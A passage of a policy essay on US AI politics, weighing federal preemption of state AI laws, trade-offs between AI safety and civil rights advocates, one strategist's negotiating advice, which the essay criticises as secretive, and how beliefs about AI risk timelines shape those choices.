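Safety advocates have therefore refused some trades and welcomed others. The LessWrong commentary *The Federal AI Policy Framework* rejected the White House's March 2026 framework because it would override the most important state laws and replace them with "essentially nothing". The Institute for Law & AI opposed the June draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption would be an excellent first step. Some conservatives reject federal preemption entirely, including Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, who called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner.

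Leicht wanted a deal before the midterms because he expected safety advocates to lose influence as AI became a bigger political issue. By January 2026, he expected deadlock until the elections and a new opportunity afterwards (*The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*). So far, waiting has improved the terms on offer, since Representative Trahan has proposed letting states keep stricter laws, but those terms will matter little unless Congress passes them.

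His advice on how to negotiate is harder to defend. He recommended that talks begin in private, and that groups with close allies "voice mild alibi reservations" in public while telling congressional offices that they would not fight the deal. Such secrecy, though common in politics, would keep civil rights groups from defending laws they had worked for. They could also find out, since he published the plan, and that would damage trust.

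### Facts, values and timing

Several of these disagreements are factual, and researchers could investigate them. They could ask legislators whether endorsing a hiring bill later lost a safety group meetings or votes. They could also check how often partners defended frontier clauses during negotiations, and whether experienced bias auditors do better work on frontier audits. A deeper factual dispute is over the chance that AI systems will escape human control, which Bristow and colleagues think is the main difference between people in AI ethics and people in AI safety. Someone who considers that chance negligible has no reason to give up anything for a frontier law meant to prevent it.

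Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. According to Bristow and colleagues, the safety camp's work mostly reflects concern for the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the ethics camp gives priority to people who already bear the heaviest burdens. Suppose a trade slightly reduced the chance of a catastrophe but weakened job applicants' protection from biased software. People who add up benefits across everyone might accept it, but those who give priority to the disadvantaged might refuse, although a catastrophe would probably hurt disadvantaged people too.

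Many civil rights advocates would object to the trade for a different reason, which is that people are owed protection from discrimination and others have no right to concede it. This is a strong objection to bargaining away someone else's protection, especially without consulting them. It is a much weaker objection to staying silent, because every organisation has to choose what to work on, and a safety group that ignores a hiring bill takes nothing from the bill's supporters.

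The choice also depends on how soon dangerous systems will arrive. If they are a decade or more away, there is time to train auditors, build trust between the camps and correct a bad law. That favors cheaper harm-based bills and joint campaigns. It also makes a permanent federal ceiling on state rules less attractive, because Congress might not update it. If dangerous systems are a year or two away, new auditors will come too late, and an imperfect federal law that takes effect quickly may be worth major concessions.

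Leicht's advice to save political capital suits a case in which AI becomes dangerous gradually and smaller accidents give advocates a better moment to act. He acknowledged in 2024 that his argument was less persuasive if the danger could arrive abruptly, without such warnings. The argument is also weaker once the warnings have come. A 2026 forum post, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, argues that catastrophe is plausibly only a few years away and that the events around Anthropic's Fable 5 brought a brief period of attention. Advocates who agree have little reason to keep saving their political capital.
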